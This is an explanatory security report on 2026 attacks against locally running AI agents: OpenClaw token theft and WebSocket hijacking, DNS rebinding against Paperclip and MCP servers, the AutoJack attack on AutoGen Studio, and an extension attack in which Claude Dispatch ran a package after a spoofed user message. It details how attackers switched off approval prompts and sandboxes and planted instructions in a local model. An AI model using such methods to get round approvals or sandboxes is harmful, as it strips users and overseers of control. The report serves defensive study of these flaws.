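When Oasis published ClawJacked in February 2026, most browsers opened such connections without telling the user. Since October 2025, Chrome and Edge had asked permission before letting a public website send ordinary requests to the visitor's computer or home network, but they did not ask for WebSockets. Firefox had a similar prompt that covered WebSockets, but only for users who had set its tracking protection to strict. All three now show the prompt for WebSockets to all users. The table shows what happens when a public web page tries to open an unencrypted WebSocket to the loopback address.

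| Browser | February 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Connects silently | Asks the user, from version 147 (April 7) |
| Edge | Connects silently | Asks the user, from version 147 (April 10) |
| Firefox | Connects silently unless tracking protection is strict | Asks the user, from version 154 (August 18) |
| Safari | Blocks pages served over HTTPS, allows pages served over HTTP | No prompt as of August |

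Chrome's developers had planned the change for version 144, but it was delayed, which Chromium's *Intent to Extend Experiment* attributes to holidays and concerns from business customers. The change received final approval in March (Chromium, *Intent to Ship*, 2026) and shipped in Chrome 147 (Chrome for Developers, *Chrome 147*, 2026). Edge 147 included the same restriction (Microsoft, 2026) and was released on April 10 (Microsoft, 2026). In July, Mozilla announced that Firefox 153 would ask all users about local connections by default (*Firefox Release Notes*, 2026). CyberInsider, a security news site, reports that version 154 extended the protection to WebSockets. In the four weeks between those versions (MDN, *Firefox 154 release notes for developers*, 2026), Firefox users could still be exposed to this attack with the new protection turned on.

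The prompts follow *Local Network Access*, a draft standard from the Web Incubator Community Group (WICG). It sorts addresses into loopback (the visitor's own computer), local (a private network) and public. A browser that follows it asks the visitor for permission before a page from a public address can connect to a private network or to the visitor's computer. A page served from the visitor's computer needs no permission to connect to a server there, so a developer who opens a malicious project in a local preview may see no prompt.

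In Chrome, only pages served over HTTPS can ask for this permission, apart from plain HTTP sites that have signed up for a temporary exemption. Chrome's notice says that the restriction does not cover Android WebView, the component that many Android apps use to display web pages, and that company administrators can approve sites in advance or postpone the restriction. Web pages on some work computers may therefore still connect without asking.

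The change matters for ClawJacked and Kanban because a page now needs the user's permission before it can attack an unpatched copy. But this protection depends on the user understanding the prompt. According to QZ, whose program QZ Tray accepts connections from web pages, Chrome users see a prompt that a site wants to "access other apps and services on this device." The prompt does not mention an AI agent or what the site could do with one. Chrome has separate permissions for the private network and the loopback address (Chao, 2026, *Intent to Ship*), but neither is limited to a particular program. A user who lets a site connect to a printing program therefore also lets it try to connect to the gateway's port. If an attacker later breaks into that site, the user may never see another prompt.

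Legitimate software depends on local connections, so browsers did not take the simpler course of refusing them all. In the discussion of Mohanathas's request *Don't treat loopback addresses … as mixed content* (2017), a representative of Arduino, which makes programmable circuit boards, explains that its website has to talk to a local program. Zotero, a reference manager, needs the same for its Word extension. Chrome's counter recorded WebSocket connections to local addresses in about 0.1% of page loads, though fraud-detection scripts probably inflate that figure.

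That discussion began with a request for Safari to let HTTPS pages connect to servers on the loopback address, as Chrome did. Developers of WebKit, the engine inside Safari, objected on security grounds. Safari blocks these connections as mixed content, meaning unencrypted traffic from an encrypted page. Luz calls it the strictest browser for that reason, but this description covers only HTTPS pages. In March 2026 a developer wrote in the same discussion that their site sends Safari users to an unencrypted version so that it can connect to a local program. An attacker can also serve an unencrypted page, so Safari users can't count on the browser to protect an unpatched gateway.

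John Wilander, speaking for WebKit in the discussion, called prompts a "last resort" because most people cannot judge whether a site needs access. He preferred to restrict what the site can do, for example by letting it connect to only one port. That would stop a page from searching for open ports, but a page that already knows the gateway's default port could choose that one first.

WebKit has nevertheless begun to build a check based on the same draft standard. *Add the Local Network Access check algorithm and a NetworkProcess-resident permission stub* (Gower, July 2026) describes code that decides when a page needs permission. Because WebKit has no prompt yet, the code refuses every such case. *Widen IPAddressSpace to distinguish loopback from other local addresses* (Gower, 2026) adds that the design has to treat loopback connections more permissively than connections to other devices.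 Whether the check protects an agent on the user's own machine will depend on how much more permissive that treatment is.

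## How a link can steal the gateway's token

A long random token would have defeated the password guessing in ClawJacked, but its length doesn't help if the owner's browser sends it to an attacker. Before version 2026.1.29, a flaw in OpenClaw's Control UI made this possible (CVE-2026-25253, CVSS score 8.8). If someone had logged in to the dashboard and later opened a malicious page in the same browser, the attacker received the gateway's token and could then run commands on the computer.

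Two security companies, Ethiack and depthfirst, found the flaw independently in late January 2026, each with an automated tool. *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours* (Branquinho, 2026) describes how Hackian, Ethiack's AI program for security testing, was given only the web address of a test installation and confirmed the leak about 1 hour and 40 minutes later. The depthfirst tool analyzed OpenClaw's source code, and the company's researcher Mav Levin used the result to build a complete attack. Both companies sell such tools and advertise them in their posts, but OpenClaw's maintainers confirmed the flaw. Snyk's *Credential Exposure Affecting openclaw package* (2026) credits both Levin and Ethiack's André Baptista.

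### What the Control UI did with a link

The Control UI runs in the browser and does not have to talk to the gateway that served it. OpenClaw's *Control UI* gives the reason: a developer may want to run the page on a laptop while the gateway runs elsewhere. A link to the page can therefore include the address of another gateway. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) follows that address through three source files:

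1. The page read the address from the link and saved it in the browser's storage as its gateway.
2. As soon as it had applied its settings, the page connected to the saved gateway.
3. During the handshake, the page sent the saved token.

The page kept the gateway's address and token as separate settings, so a link that replaced the address left the token in place, and the page sent the old gateway's token to the new one. A reviewer who looked at any one of the files involved would have found little to object to, because remembering a chosen gateway saves typing, people expect a dashboard to connect when it loads, and a client has to present its token to log in.

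Browsers keep separate storage for each origin, so the attacker's page could not read the token in the Control UI's storage. But any page can open a link to the Control UI, which has the same address on most installations. The attacker's page opened one in another window, and the link specified the attacker's server as the gateway. The Control UI then read the token from its own storage and sent it to that server.

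This attack worked only if the victim had logged in to the Control UI in that browser. Someone who used OpenClaw only through WhatsApp had no token there to steal, but this was probably uncommon, since OpenClaw describes a setup program that opens the dashboard automatically. A password was safer than a token against this attack because the page kept passwords only in memory, so a newly opened window would have had none to send. However, ClawJacked exploited guessable passwords.

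MITRE classifies the flaw as the transfer of a resource to a place where it does not belong, while Snyk classifies it as the storage of a password in plain text. MITRE's label fits better because encrypting the stored token would not have stopped the leak. The page has to be able to read the token to log in.

### Reaching a gateway on the loopback address

If the gateway was reachable from the internet, the attacker could log in with the stolen token from anywhere. But according to depthfirst, most people ran OpenClaw on their own computers, where the attacker's server could not reach the gateway to use the token.

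Levin got past this with a second flaw. In January the gateway did not check the Origin header of WebSocket connections, so the attacker's page, still open in the victim's browser, could connect to it by cross-site WebSocket hijacking. The Control UI had already sent the token to the attacker's server, which passed it back to the page, and the page used it to log in to the gateway. The login also needed a device identity, which Branquinho's version created for itself. Neither company mentions a pairing prompt, probably because the gateway automatically approved devices on the loopback address.

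Either flaw alone would have done much less damage to a gateway on a private computer. With an origin check, the attacker would have had the token but no way to reach the gateway from outside. Without the token, the page could have connected, but the gateway would have refused the login.

The maintainers' advisory, reproduced in OSV's *OpenClaw/Clawdbot has 1-Click RCE via Authentication Token Exfiltration From gatewayUrl* (2026), says that loopback gateways were vulnerable because the victim's browser makes the outbound connection. This explains how the token was stolen, but using it took a separate connection from the browser to the gateway. The advisory's account of the root cause does not mention the missing origin check.

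Chrome's newer permission prompt for local connections would interrupt the login but not the leak, because in the leak a page served from the visitor's own computer connects to a public server. With an unpatched gateway, the token would still leave the computer without any prompt.

### Switching off the approval prompts and the sandbox

The stolen token carried the operator.admin and operator.approvals scopes. Owners administer the gateway through the Control UI, and OpenClaw lists editing the configuration file and the approval rules among the UI's functions. With the token, the attacker's page could make the same changes through the same interface.

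Levin's page changed two settings. It stopped the gateway from asking the user before running dangerous commands, and it moved the agent's commands out of the Docker container and onto the host. It then ran a harmless test command there. According to depthfirst, all of this took milliseconds after the victim opened the page, and the victim did not have to type or approve anything. Because both protections could be turned off in the settings, the attack did not need a flaw in Docker or in the approval code.

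At the end of Ethiack's attack, the page sent the agent a chat message asking it to run commands, and the agent ran them. Unlike Levin's attack, which did not involve the model, this one depended on the model complying and on the approval rules the owner had set.

depthfirst says that OpenClaw asked before dangerous commands by default, whereas the project's current documentation describes a default that allows every command without asking. The default may have changed since January. On an installation with the present one, an intruder would have no prompts to turn off.

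The Hacker News asked Levin whether managing the safety features through the same interface was an architectural limitation. Levin replied by email that the sandbox and guardrails "were designed to contain malicious actions of an LLM", for example after a prompt injection, and that users might wrongly expect them to limit the damage from this flaw. OpenClaw's trust model supports this reading. The sandbox confines commands that the model proposes, and the operator can choose whether to use it, as can anyone who logs in with the operator's token.

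Levin's answer leaves open whether the design itself is at fault. Owners need a way to change these settings, and a browser page is convenient, but the gateway could have required more than the token to turn off a protection, such as confirmation at the machine itself. An intruder could then still have read the victim's chats and sent messages in their name, but reaching the host would have been harder.

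### What version 2026.1.29 changed

Since version 2026.1.29, the Control UI asks the user to confirm a new gateway address before it connects. Ethiack reported the flaw on January 26 and proposed a fix the next day, and the maintainers merged a fix on January 28. The Hacker News dates the release to January 30, but Branquinho's post is dated January 29, so a description of the attack may have been public for a day before most users could install the update.

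Owners checking old installations should treat every version before 2026.1.29 as vulnerable. depthfirst gives 2026.1.24-1 as the last affected version, but OpenClaw's *Changelog* lists two later releases, 2026.1.24-2 and 2026.1.24-3, and doesn't mention the fix in either. The project also renamed its package from clawdbot to openclaw in the release that fixed the flaw, so a search for openclaw can miss vulnerable copies.

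SonicWall's *From Token Theft to Full System Takeover* describes the confirmation as a deterrent to simple one-click attacks, since the user now has to take another step. But a user who confirmed would still have sent the token, and the gateway still accepted connections from any website. The project dealt with both problems over the following days.

OpenClaw's follow-up commit added the origin check. The gateway accepted a browser connection if the page came from the gateway's own address, if both page and gateway were on the loopback address, or if the owner had listed the page's origin. The loopback rule helps developers who test the Control UI on their own computer, but it also admits pages from any other local program. The check covered only some clients, and ClawJacked exploited this gap later in February.

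The same commit protected the confirmation against clickjacking, in which an attacker's page loads another site in an invisible frame and tricks the visitor into clicking a button in it. The gateway now instructs browsers not to display the Control UI inside other pages. The Control UI also ignores a new gateway address unless the UI is running in its own window.

Since version 2026.2.3, anyone who points OpenClaw's command-line tool, terminal interface or one of the agent's tools at a different gateway must supply a token or password for it. Previously, the program fell back on the saved one. According to the commit message, an intermediate version exempted local and private addresses after a reviewer objected that the rule could disrupt people who switch between gateways on their own network. The final code has no exemption. That was the better choice, because on a shared office or café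 network, anyone could be running the machine behind a private address.

The Control UI's documentation has the same rule. According to later versions, the page keeps a token only for the current browser tab and the selected gateway. This corrects the original mistake, because a link that changes the address no longer brings the old token with it, and there is no saved token if the link opens in a new tab.

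### Why owners had to replace their tokens

Updating the software does not change the token, so the gateway would still accept a token stolen before the update. An attacker with the token could connect directly to a gateway reachable from the internet.

A gateway on the loopback address was also vulnerable. Version 2026.1.29 still had no origin check, so a malicious page could have logged in with a token stolen earlier. After a later version added the check, a page could still bypass it the way ClawJacked did, until version 2026.2.25. A token stolen in January would therefore probably have worked from a web page for most of February, even if the owner installed the first fix the day it came out. This is an inference from the sequence of fixes, not a documented attack.

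depthfirst advised users to replace their tokens if they suspected a leak. Few would have had grounds for suspicion. The token went from the browser straight to the attacker's server, so the gateway had nothing to log until somebody used it. The victim might have noticed that the Control UI was set to an unfamiliar gateway, because the vulnerable page saved the attacker's address, but an attacker could have changed it back. Replacing a token takes little effort, so it made sense for anyone who had browsed the web with a vulnerable version.

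The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026), a notice to its staff and students, came closer to this. It recommended that anyone who had used a vulnerable version while visiting untrusted sites replace their tokens and credentials. Credentials other than the gateway token matter because an intruder with administrator access could have found API keys and logins through the agent. The university also advised users to watch for unauthorized configuration changes. Owners should check especially that approval prompts are still on and that commands still run in the sandbox.

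The notice, dated February 4, reported no confirmed widespread exploitation. In an assessment made the day before and included in MITRE's record, CISA noted that working attack code existed but judged that attackers could not automate the attack, presumably because each victim has to open a page. Both reports are early, and a theft that leaves so little trace would be easy to miss.

### Addresses that somebody else chose

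A program should send a credential only to the server it is meant for. Browsers, for example, return cookies only to the site that set them. OpenClaw did not tie its token to a server, and the same mistake appeared elsewhere in the project, with the destination address coming from a different source each time.

GitLab's *OpenClaw Gateway tool allowed unrestricted gatewayUrl override* (2026) describes a flaw in one of the agent's own tools, which accepted a gateway address from the model. Version 2026.2.14 fixed it. GitLab's advisory database also records a flaw from March and lists a fix for it. When an owner set up the command-line tool to use a remote gateway, the tool accepted gateways it had discovered and saved their addresses without asking whether the owner trusted them. It could then send the owner's credentials to those gateways.

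In a third case, the developers restricted the addresses too loosely. OpenClaw's optional extension for Microsoft Teams downloads the files attached to messages. According to GitLab's *OpenClaw MS Teams inbound attachment downloader leaks bearer tokens* (2026), if a server refused a download, the extension could try again with an access token attached. It allowed servers based on how their names ended, and some of the permitted endings belonged to services shared by many unrelated customers. A message could therefore point to a server that matched the list but belonged to somebody else. Version 2026.2.1 restricted these retries, according to its changelog.

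A link can also leak credentials it contains. GitLab's *OpenClaw's dashboard leaked gateway auth material via browser URL/query and localStorage* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's Mac app used to open the Control UI through a link containing the gateway's token and password, which the browser could save in its history. OpenClaw has since fixed this. If a link must contain a token, its documentation recommends putting the token after the # sign, because browsers do not send that part of an address to the server.

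Asking the user to confirm a new address helps only if the user can tell a good address from a bad one. A stronger method is to never send the secret. OpenClaw's handshake already protects the device's private key this way, using it only to sign the gateway's challenge, but the client sends the token in full. If the client instead proved its identity by signing a message that included the address it was connecting to, a hostile server would receive nothing that the real gateway would accept. Passkeys, which replace passwords on many websites, work this way.

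## DNS rebinding, the agent's own browser and browser extensions

An origin check, such as the one OpenClaw's maintainers added in February 2026, stops ordinary cross-site WebSocket hijacking. But an attacker can also make the hostile page and the local server look like the same site, get the user's own agent to open the page, or use a browser extension to act from inside a site the server accepts. Researchers demonstrated all three methods against agent software in 2026.

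### How DNS rebinding makes two servers look like one site

An origin includes a host name but not the numeric address of the machine behind it. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates host names into numeric addresses. The owner of a name can change its address at any time, as websites do when they move to a new server.

In DNS rebinding, the attacker owns a domain name and serves a page from it. After the victim opens the page, the attacker makes the domain point to 127.0.0.1. When the page's script next sends a request to its own domain, the browser connects to the victim's computer. GitHub's *DNS rebinding attacks explained* describes this as a way around the same-origin policy that needs no permission through CORS. The port must also stay the same, but most local tools listen on a well-known default port, so the attacker can serve the page from the same port.

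Rebinding gives an attacker more access than cross-site WebSocket hijacking does. The browser treats the local server as part of the page's own site, so its limits on HTTP requests to other sites no longer apply. The page then has full access to a control channel that uses plain HTTP without a WebSocket.

The two headers show the difference. The table leaves out the scheme and port.

| Who sends the request | Host | Origin |
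|---|---|---|
| The local server's own page | 127.0.0.1 | 127.0.0.1 |
| A hostile page, by cross-site WebSocket hijacking | 127.0.0.1 | The hostile site |
| A hostile page, after DNS rebinding | The hostile site | The hostile site |

Some servers check the origin by comparing the Origin and Host headers and accepting the request if they match. This works under whatever name the owner gives the server, but it doesn't stop rebinding. A fixed list of accepted origins is safer, but it can still let some read requests through. Browsers omit the Origin header from simple read requests to a page's own site, and many servers accept requests without it because command-line tools don't send it either.

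The Host header is the more reliable test. The browser sets it to the hostname the script requested, which is still the attacker's after rebinding. A local server that accepts only 127.0.0.1 and localhost in this header therefore refuses every rebound request. The check does not stop cross-site hijacking, where the Host header is correct, so a server needs both checks. An owner who puts the server behind a domain name has to add that name to the accepted ones, and may be tempted to turn the check off instead.

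A rebinding page doesn't have the user's credentials, because a page on the attacker's domain can't read a token that the real dashboard saved. A server that requires a random token would still reject its requests. Rebinding is dangerous mainly for servers that treat a local connection as sufficient authentication.

The permission prompts that Chrome, Edge and Firefox introduced should also help, because the draft standard behind them uses a connection's IP address rather than its host name.

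### Paperclip's local mode

Paperclip is an open-source program for running groups of AI agents with assigned work, which its developers call "zero-human companies". Layani explains in *Breaking the Paperclip* that it starts agents through components called adapters, one of which is designed to launch whatever command the agent's settings contain. Anyone who can add and start an agent can therefore run commands with the rights of the account that runs Paperclip.

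On a developer's own computer, Paperclip runs by default in a mode called local_trusted. The server listens only on the loopback address, and Layani sums up the assumption behind the mode as "Localhost means the local user." Versions before the fix treated every request as coming from an administrator of the whole installation and required no login or token.

The server also accepted any name in the Host header. Layani showed that a web page could therefore reach it by DNS rebinding, import an agent and start it, which ran the agent's command with the developer's rights. The victim only had to open the page while Paperclip was running. Unlike the ClawJacked attack on OpenClaw, this one did not require the page to guess a password. The advisory, GHSA-x8hx-rhr2-9rf7, gives the flaw a CVSS score of 9.6.

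Layani's team documented the attack on macOS with Firefox. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the attack hasn't been publicly shown to work on every browser and operating system, and found no authoritative report of real attacks as of August 5, 2026. That is some reassurance, although a rebound request would have looked like any other request from Paperclip's administrator.

The developers' main fix was to check the host name in local mode. According to The Hacker News, this check now runs before the code that assigns an identity to the request. Paperclip makes every local caller an administrator, so this order stops a request with a foreign host name before it gains those rights. Paperclip now also checks which adapters an imported agent uses, blocks the command-running adapter in a restricted type of import meant for agents, and can hold new agents until somebody approves them.

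Owners had some trouble finding out which version they needed. GitHub labels the release v2026.416.0, but the files inside it give the version as 0.3.1, and in August the advisory still listed no fixed version. The flaw received a CVE number on August 21, and NVD's *CVE-2026-77087 Detail* (2026) lists versions before 0.3.1 as vulnerable. The Hacker News examined the source code of v2026.416.0, found the host name check in it and advised owners to install that version or later.

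As its developers and the people who found the flaw describe it, the fix leaves local mode's basic assumption in place. Another program on the same computer, or another user's account on a shared one, can still connect as an administrator because they can put any name in the Host header. Networked Paperclip installations had a separate flaw that let a newly registered account gain similar power.

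### The same gap in MCP tools

Forkast compares Paperclip's flaw with one from a year earlier in MCP Inspector (CVE-2025-49596), which developers use to test MCP servers. Many MCP servers are local programs, so a tool that connects to them must be able to start them. MCP Inspector did this through a small local server that did not require credentials. Its maintainers fixed the flaw in version 0.14.1.

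The fix in one tool did not protect the others. A GCVE advisory from July 30, 2026, describes a library for building MCP servers whose HTTP request handler checked neither the Host nor the Origin header. A gap in a library is worse than a gap in one program because every local server built on the library has the same gap unless its developer adds the check.

*Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, August 2026) describes a product that installs OpenClaw together with a server that runs a language model on the user's own machine. The server can check host names, but the check was off. According to the security site Expert Insights (2026), the installer made the server listen on all network interfaces, which disables the check. That left only the server's CORS rules to block hostile pages, and the researchers bypassed them with DNS rebinding.

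The page in that attack reached the model but not the runtime. Itach and Luz found that it could plant instructions in the model that would keep influencing the agent after the victim closed the page. An owner who checked only the agent's settings and memory would miss these instructions.

### AutoJack: when the agent opens the page

In the attacks described so far, the victim opens the hostile page. Many agents can also browse the web and may open such a page themselves, often in a headless browser, which loads pages and runs their scripts without showing a window. If the agent runs on the user's computer, so do the scripts, and the user may never know that the agent visited the page.

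Microsoft (2026) demonstrated such an attack, called AutoJack, on AutoGen Studio, a web interface for building and testing agents with Microsoft Research's AutoGen framework. AutoGen Studio's documentation describes it as a prototype for developers. Microsoft's security team wrote a small agent that summarizes web pages, ran it on the same machine as AutoGen Studio and gave it the address of a hostile page. The page's script connected to AutoGen Studio, which opened the Calculator program on the developer's desktop. An attacker could instead steer the agent to the page by posting a comment on a legitimate news site.

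Microsoft attributes the result to three weaknesses in the WebSocket endpoint through which AutoGen Studio managed MCP servers:

- **Origin.** The server accepted connections from pages on localhost or 127.0.0.1, and Microsoft argues that whatever a local agent opens counts as local.
- **Authentication.** The program's login check skipped this endpoint, because the developers intended the endpoint to do its own checking. It never did. An owner who turned on login through GitHub, for example, protected the rest of the interface but not this part.
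- **Commands.** The endpoint let the caller choose which program to start as an MCP server. It had no list of permitted programs, so it would start anything.

Microsoft's account of the first weakness is hard to reconcile with how browsers normally behave. Even a headless browser sends an Origin header, which for a page from the attacker's site identifies that site, no matter who opened the page. A working origin check should have refused the connection, yet Microsoft reports that the full demonstration worked. The server's list of accepted sites may have been part of its CORS settings, which do not cover WebSockets. That would fit Microsoft's classification of the weakness as CWE-1385, the category for missing origin checks on WebSockets, but the post doesn't confirm it.

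The argument is sounder for agents that do more than browse. Microsoft also mentions tools that let an agent fetch pages or run code outside a browser. If a hostile page gets the agent to run code, that code can fake the Origin and Host headers, so neither an origin check nor a list of accepted host names would stop it.

Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning that someone without the program's authority gets it to act on their behalf. The agent is allowed to open web pages and to connect to programs on the same computer. Each permission is reasonable alone, but together they give the open web a route to every local server that trusts other programs on that computer.

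The vulnerability affected only developers who built AutoGen Studio from the main branch of its public source code after the MCP feature was added and before the fix. The vulnerable endpoint was never in the package that most users install from the Python Package Index (PyPI), which Microsoft's researchers confirmed by searching all 55 Python files of the current release, 0.4.2.2. Microsoft advises the affected developers to use a build that includes commit b047730 or later.

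Since that commit, AutoGen Studio stores the details of an MCP server itself before the WebSocket opens, and the connecting client can only name a stored entry. A page can therefore no longer supply a command along with the connection. The login check also no longer skips the MCP endpoints, but this helps only owners who have turned on authentication, which is optional.

Microsoft recommends requiring a login on every local control channel, whatever the origin of the request, and allowing MCP tools to start only listed programs. It also advises against running AutoGen Studio on the same machine as an agent that browses untrusted pages. Where people need both, the agent should have its own operating system account, container or virtual machine. None of these measures depends on the Microsoft security products that the post also promotes.

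The new browser prompts offer uncertain protection here because they rely on a person who is watching the screen and can refuse. With a headless browser, the outcome depends on how the automation software responds to a permission request, and a developer whose local test page won't load may grant the permission in advance.

### ThisBash: an extension inside a trusted site

A browser extension is a small program that users add to their browser, such as an ad blocker or password manager. Web pages can't interfere with other sites, but many extensions can, because users give them permission to read and change the pages they visit. When an extension runs a script in a claude.ai page, the script acts as part of that page, so its requests come from claude.ai and use the visitor's login.

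In November 2026, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* showed how this could lead from the browser to the operating system. The target was Dispatch, a Claude feature that, according to Anthropic's *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork*, lets users send tasks from a phone to Claude Desktop. The desktop app must be open on the user's computer, where it works with files, programs and connected services. Weizman found that Dispatch also accepted instructions from an ordinary logged-in session on the Claude website, although the site showed no link to the feature. Any extension that could run scripts on claude.ai could therefore send the desktop agent instructions as the user.

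In the test, the agent installed a software package, which opened the Calculator program. Claude hesitated at first because it didn't recognize the package, but went ahead after another message that seemed to come from the user. It also asked for approval before acting, but the request appeared in the web page, where the extension's script could click the approval button.

The attack defeated both the model's caution and the approval prompt because each relied on the user's answer, and the extension controlled the channel that would have carried it. Cline Kanban's terminal had a similar weakness. A script in a web page could not have reached a confirmation that appeared only in the desktop app.

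The attacker needs an extension in the user's browser, which makes this attack harder than luring someone to a page. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) explains that the extension could be malicious from the start, or legitimate but with a security flaw or a compromised update. The user also had to be logged in to both the website and the desktop app, with Dispatch turned on. The researchers reported no real attacks.

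Weizman ran the test with the browser and the desktop app on one computer. Forever Security, Weizman's employer, argues in its post that because Dispatch connects devices, an extension on a home computer could also send instructions to a work laptop if both use the same Claude account. This case is more alarming because a company can't inspect the extensions on an employee's home computer, but Forever Security hasn't demonstrated it. Forever Security sells endpoint security and says it has seen personal accounts with Dispatch turned on at customers' workplaces.

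### Anthropic's response and the end of Dispatch

According to the researchers' account in The Hacker News, Forever Security notified Anthropic on May 14. Five days later, Anthropic accepted the report as valid and closed it as a duplicate of a problem it had already found. On October 13 it told the researchers that it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of October. The attack still worked when Weizman published on November 4. Anthropic's help page from that period says that new users can't get Dispatch and that existing users can keep using it "for now", but doesn't mention the flaw.

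*Anthropic tue Claude Dispatch, son agent piloté depuis le smartphone* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced Dispatch's shutdown to users by email on November 30. It is due to begin on December 7 and proceed in stages. TuttoTech's *Anthropic dice addio a Dispatch, cosa cambia per chi usa Claude* (2026) adds that each user gets a notice in Claude seven days before losing access and can use Dispatch normally until then. After that, nobody can send it new messages or pair another phone.

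The feature will have stayed available to existing users for nearly seven months after the report. Anthropic has published no explanation of the delay. Closing Dispatch to new users limited how many people were at risk, but existing users needed to know that it was worth turning off. The researchers recommend turning it off wherever people don't need it, and checking what each browser extension is allowed to do, including after updates.

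Retiring Dispatch removes this route but doesn't address Weizman's broader objection that a logged-in web session is "not, by itself, evidence that the user authorized a command" on their computer. Weizman says the same attack works on two other Claude features that let a web session direct an agent on the user's machine, but the post includes no test of either, so the claim remains unproven. Anthropic is steering Dispatch users toward Projects, which can also have Claude work on the user's computer, according to TuttoTech. Whether an extension could misuse Projects in the same way depends on where Anthropic puts the approval step, and nobody has published a test of that.

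Anthropic had faced a related problem in the spring. Shrivastava, in *Claude's Chrome extension vulnerable to exploitation despite a fix*, reports that the security company LayerX found a way for another browser extension to give orders to Anthropic's extension, which operates web pages for the user. Anthropic's extension accepted messages from any script running on claude.ai without checking whether Anthropic or another extension had put the script there. Anthropic released an update, which LayerX considered incomplete.

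In both cases the site's name was accurate but was the wrong thing to check. A site can't easily tell its own scripts from those an extension has added to its pages. The user gave the extension access to web pages, and the agent extended that access to files and programs on the computer. This adds to the harm a malicious extension can do, even if the user has arguably already lost by installing one, since it can read their email and act in their accounts.

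### What each route gets past

The table compares the protections a local control channel might have. For the extension, this channel is the website's connection to the desktop agent.

| Route | Origin check | List of accepted host names | Required token or login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site WebSocket hijacking | Stops it | No effect | Stops it if the secret is hard to guess |
| DNS rebinding | Fails if the server only compares Origin with Host | Stops it | Stops it if the secret is hard to guess |
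| Hostile page in the agent's browser | Should stop it, despite Microsoft's account | No effect | Stops it unless that browser is logged in |
| Code that the agent runs | No effect | No effect | Stops it unless the agent can read the secret |
| Extension inside a trusted site | No effect | No effect | No effect, because the user is already logged in |

A token covers more of these routes than either header check, but how well it protects depends on where the owner keeps it. An agent that runs under the user's own account can usually read the file where the runtime stores its token. Microsoft's advice to give the browsing agent a separate account addresses this, because the operating system then stops the agent from reading the file. A separate account does not help against an extension, which needs no secret of its own. The remaining protection there is a confirmation that the user gives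 outside the browser.

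## How a limited account becomes an administrator

The attacks described so far start with a stranger who is not authorized to use the control channel. Runtimes also give out limited credentials, for example to a program that only registers new devices or to a colleague who only reads logs. Someone who steals such a credential, or misuses their own, can try to gain administrator rights. OpenClaw's maintainers fixed at least six flaws of this kind over about four weeks, in versions 2026.3.11 to 2026.4.8. Paperclip had a more serious flaw of this kind, because strangers could create the limited account themselves.

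### The rule for new tokens

When somebody approves a device, OpenClaw's gateway stores the device's roles (operator or node) and scopes in a pairing record. OpenClaw treats this record as the lasting authority on which roles and scopes the device may have.

Operators can grant rights in two ways. They can approve a device's request, which adds scopes to its record, or they can have the gateway issue a new token to an approved device, for instance when they rotate (replace) its old token. Privileges stay properly separated if a new token carries only scopes that its creator holds and that the receiving device's record contains.

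Let C be the caller's scopes, D the scopes in the device's record, and R the scopes of the new token. The rule is R ⊆ C ∩ D, so every scope in R must be in both C and D. The sets must include implied scopes, so operator.admin counts as all of them.

Suppose a helper program holds operator.pairing and operator.read, and the record of the owner's desktop computer contains operator.admin. C ∩ D then consists of operator.pairing and operator.read. The helper can request a new desktop token with operator.read without breaking the rule, but a request for one with operator.admin breaks it because that scope is in D but not in C. A gateway that compared the request only with the desktop's record would grant the operator.admin token.

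The condition on C matters because a token can be used to create other tokens. If each token's scopes are a subset of its creator's, no token in the chain can have more power than the first caller had. One operation that skips this comparison undermines the whole gateway, because the administrator token it produces passes every later check.

The condition on D limits callers who hold every permission. Without it, an administrator's program could issue a phone an operator.write token even though the phone's record allowed only reading. The condition requires someone to change the record first, and the owner can review that change.

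A device pairing for the first time has no record, so only C limits what an operator can approve. OpenClaw therefore requires approvers to hold every scope they approve, and to hold operator.admin to approve any role other than operator. The automatic approval of local devices, which ClawJacked exploited, has no human approver to check. A device repairing its pairing may list no scopes and inherit those of its old token. The gateway then has to check the inherited scopes, because an empty list would pass any comparison.

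Teams that share a gateway can also give people named roles, such as guest or maintainer. A role can remove permissions but never add them, because the gateway keeps only the scopes that the role allows and the connection has already received. The gateway has to count implied scopes here too. Because operator.write implies operator.read, someone with operator.write whose role allows only operator.read should keep read access. On gateways with named roles, people who log in through a verified identity don't receive reusable device tokens, because a token that is not tied to a person could bypass the limits of that person's role.

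### Scopes that a client declared for itself

An OpenClaw client lists the scopes it wants when it connects, and the gateway should check that list against its own records. Up to version 2026.3.11, it failed to do this for some backend programs that logged in with the gateway's shared token or password and presented no device identity (CVE-2026-22172). GCVE's *GHSA-RQPP-RJJ8-7WV8* (2026), which reproduces the project's advisory, reports that the gateway let these programs keep whatever scopes they had declared, including operator.admin.

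The gateway checked the shared secret, which established that the program could connect, but it should also have checked whether anything on the server entitled the program to those scopes. A client without a device has no pairing record to compare the list with, and the gateway should have treated that as no entitlement. Since version 2026.3.12, it removes such scopes from shared-secret connections outside the Control UI. The maintainers also added tests for this case.

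GitLab's *CVE-2026-22172* (2026) gives the flaw a CVSS score of 9.9. But an attacker needed the shared secret to exploit it, and that secret already gives full operator access on the HTTP interfaces. The flaw mattered most to owners who had given the secret to a backend program but did not want that program to administer the gateway.

The maintainers had fixed a similar flaw about two weeks earlier. According to OSV's *GHSA-553v-f69r-656j* (2026), versions 2026.2.22 to 2026.2.24 let a client with the shared secret present a new device identity and receive administrator scopes before anyone approved the device. Version 2026.2.25 required pairing for sessions with a device identity. This fix did not cover CVE-2026-22172, which concerned clients that presented no device identity.

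SecureLayer7, a security company, describes a later case of self-declared scopes on gateways behind a trusted proxy. OpenClaw's current documentation describes a safer process for these connections. The gateway first takes the scopes from the device's record and any grant to the verified user, then uses the list sent with the connection only to reduce them. A session without a device gains no scopes by declaring them.

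### A token stronger than its creator

CVE-2026-32922 is a real instance of the forbidden case in the helper program example. In versions up to 2026.3.8, a caller who held only operator.pairing could rotate the token of a device approved for operator.admin and obtain a new administrator token. NVD's *CVE-2026-32922 Detail* (2026) classifies the flaw as incorrect privilege assignment. Its severity score is 9.9 or 9.4, depending on the source.

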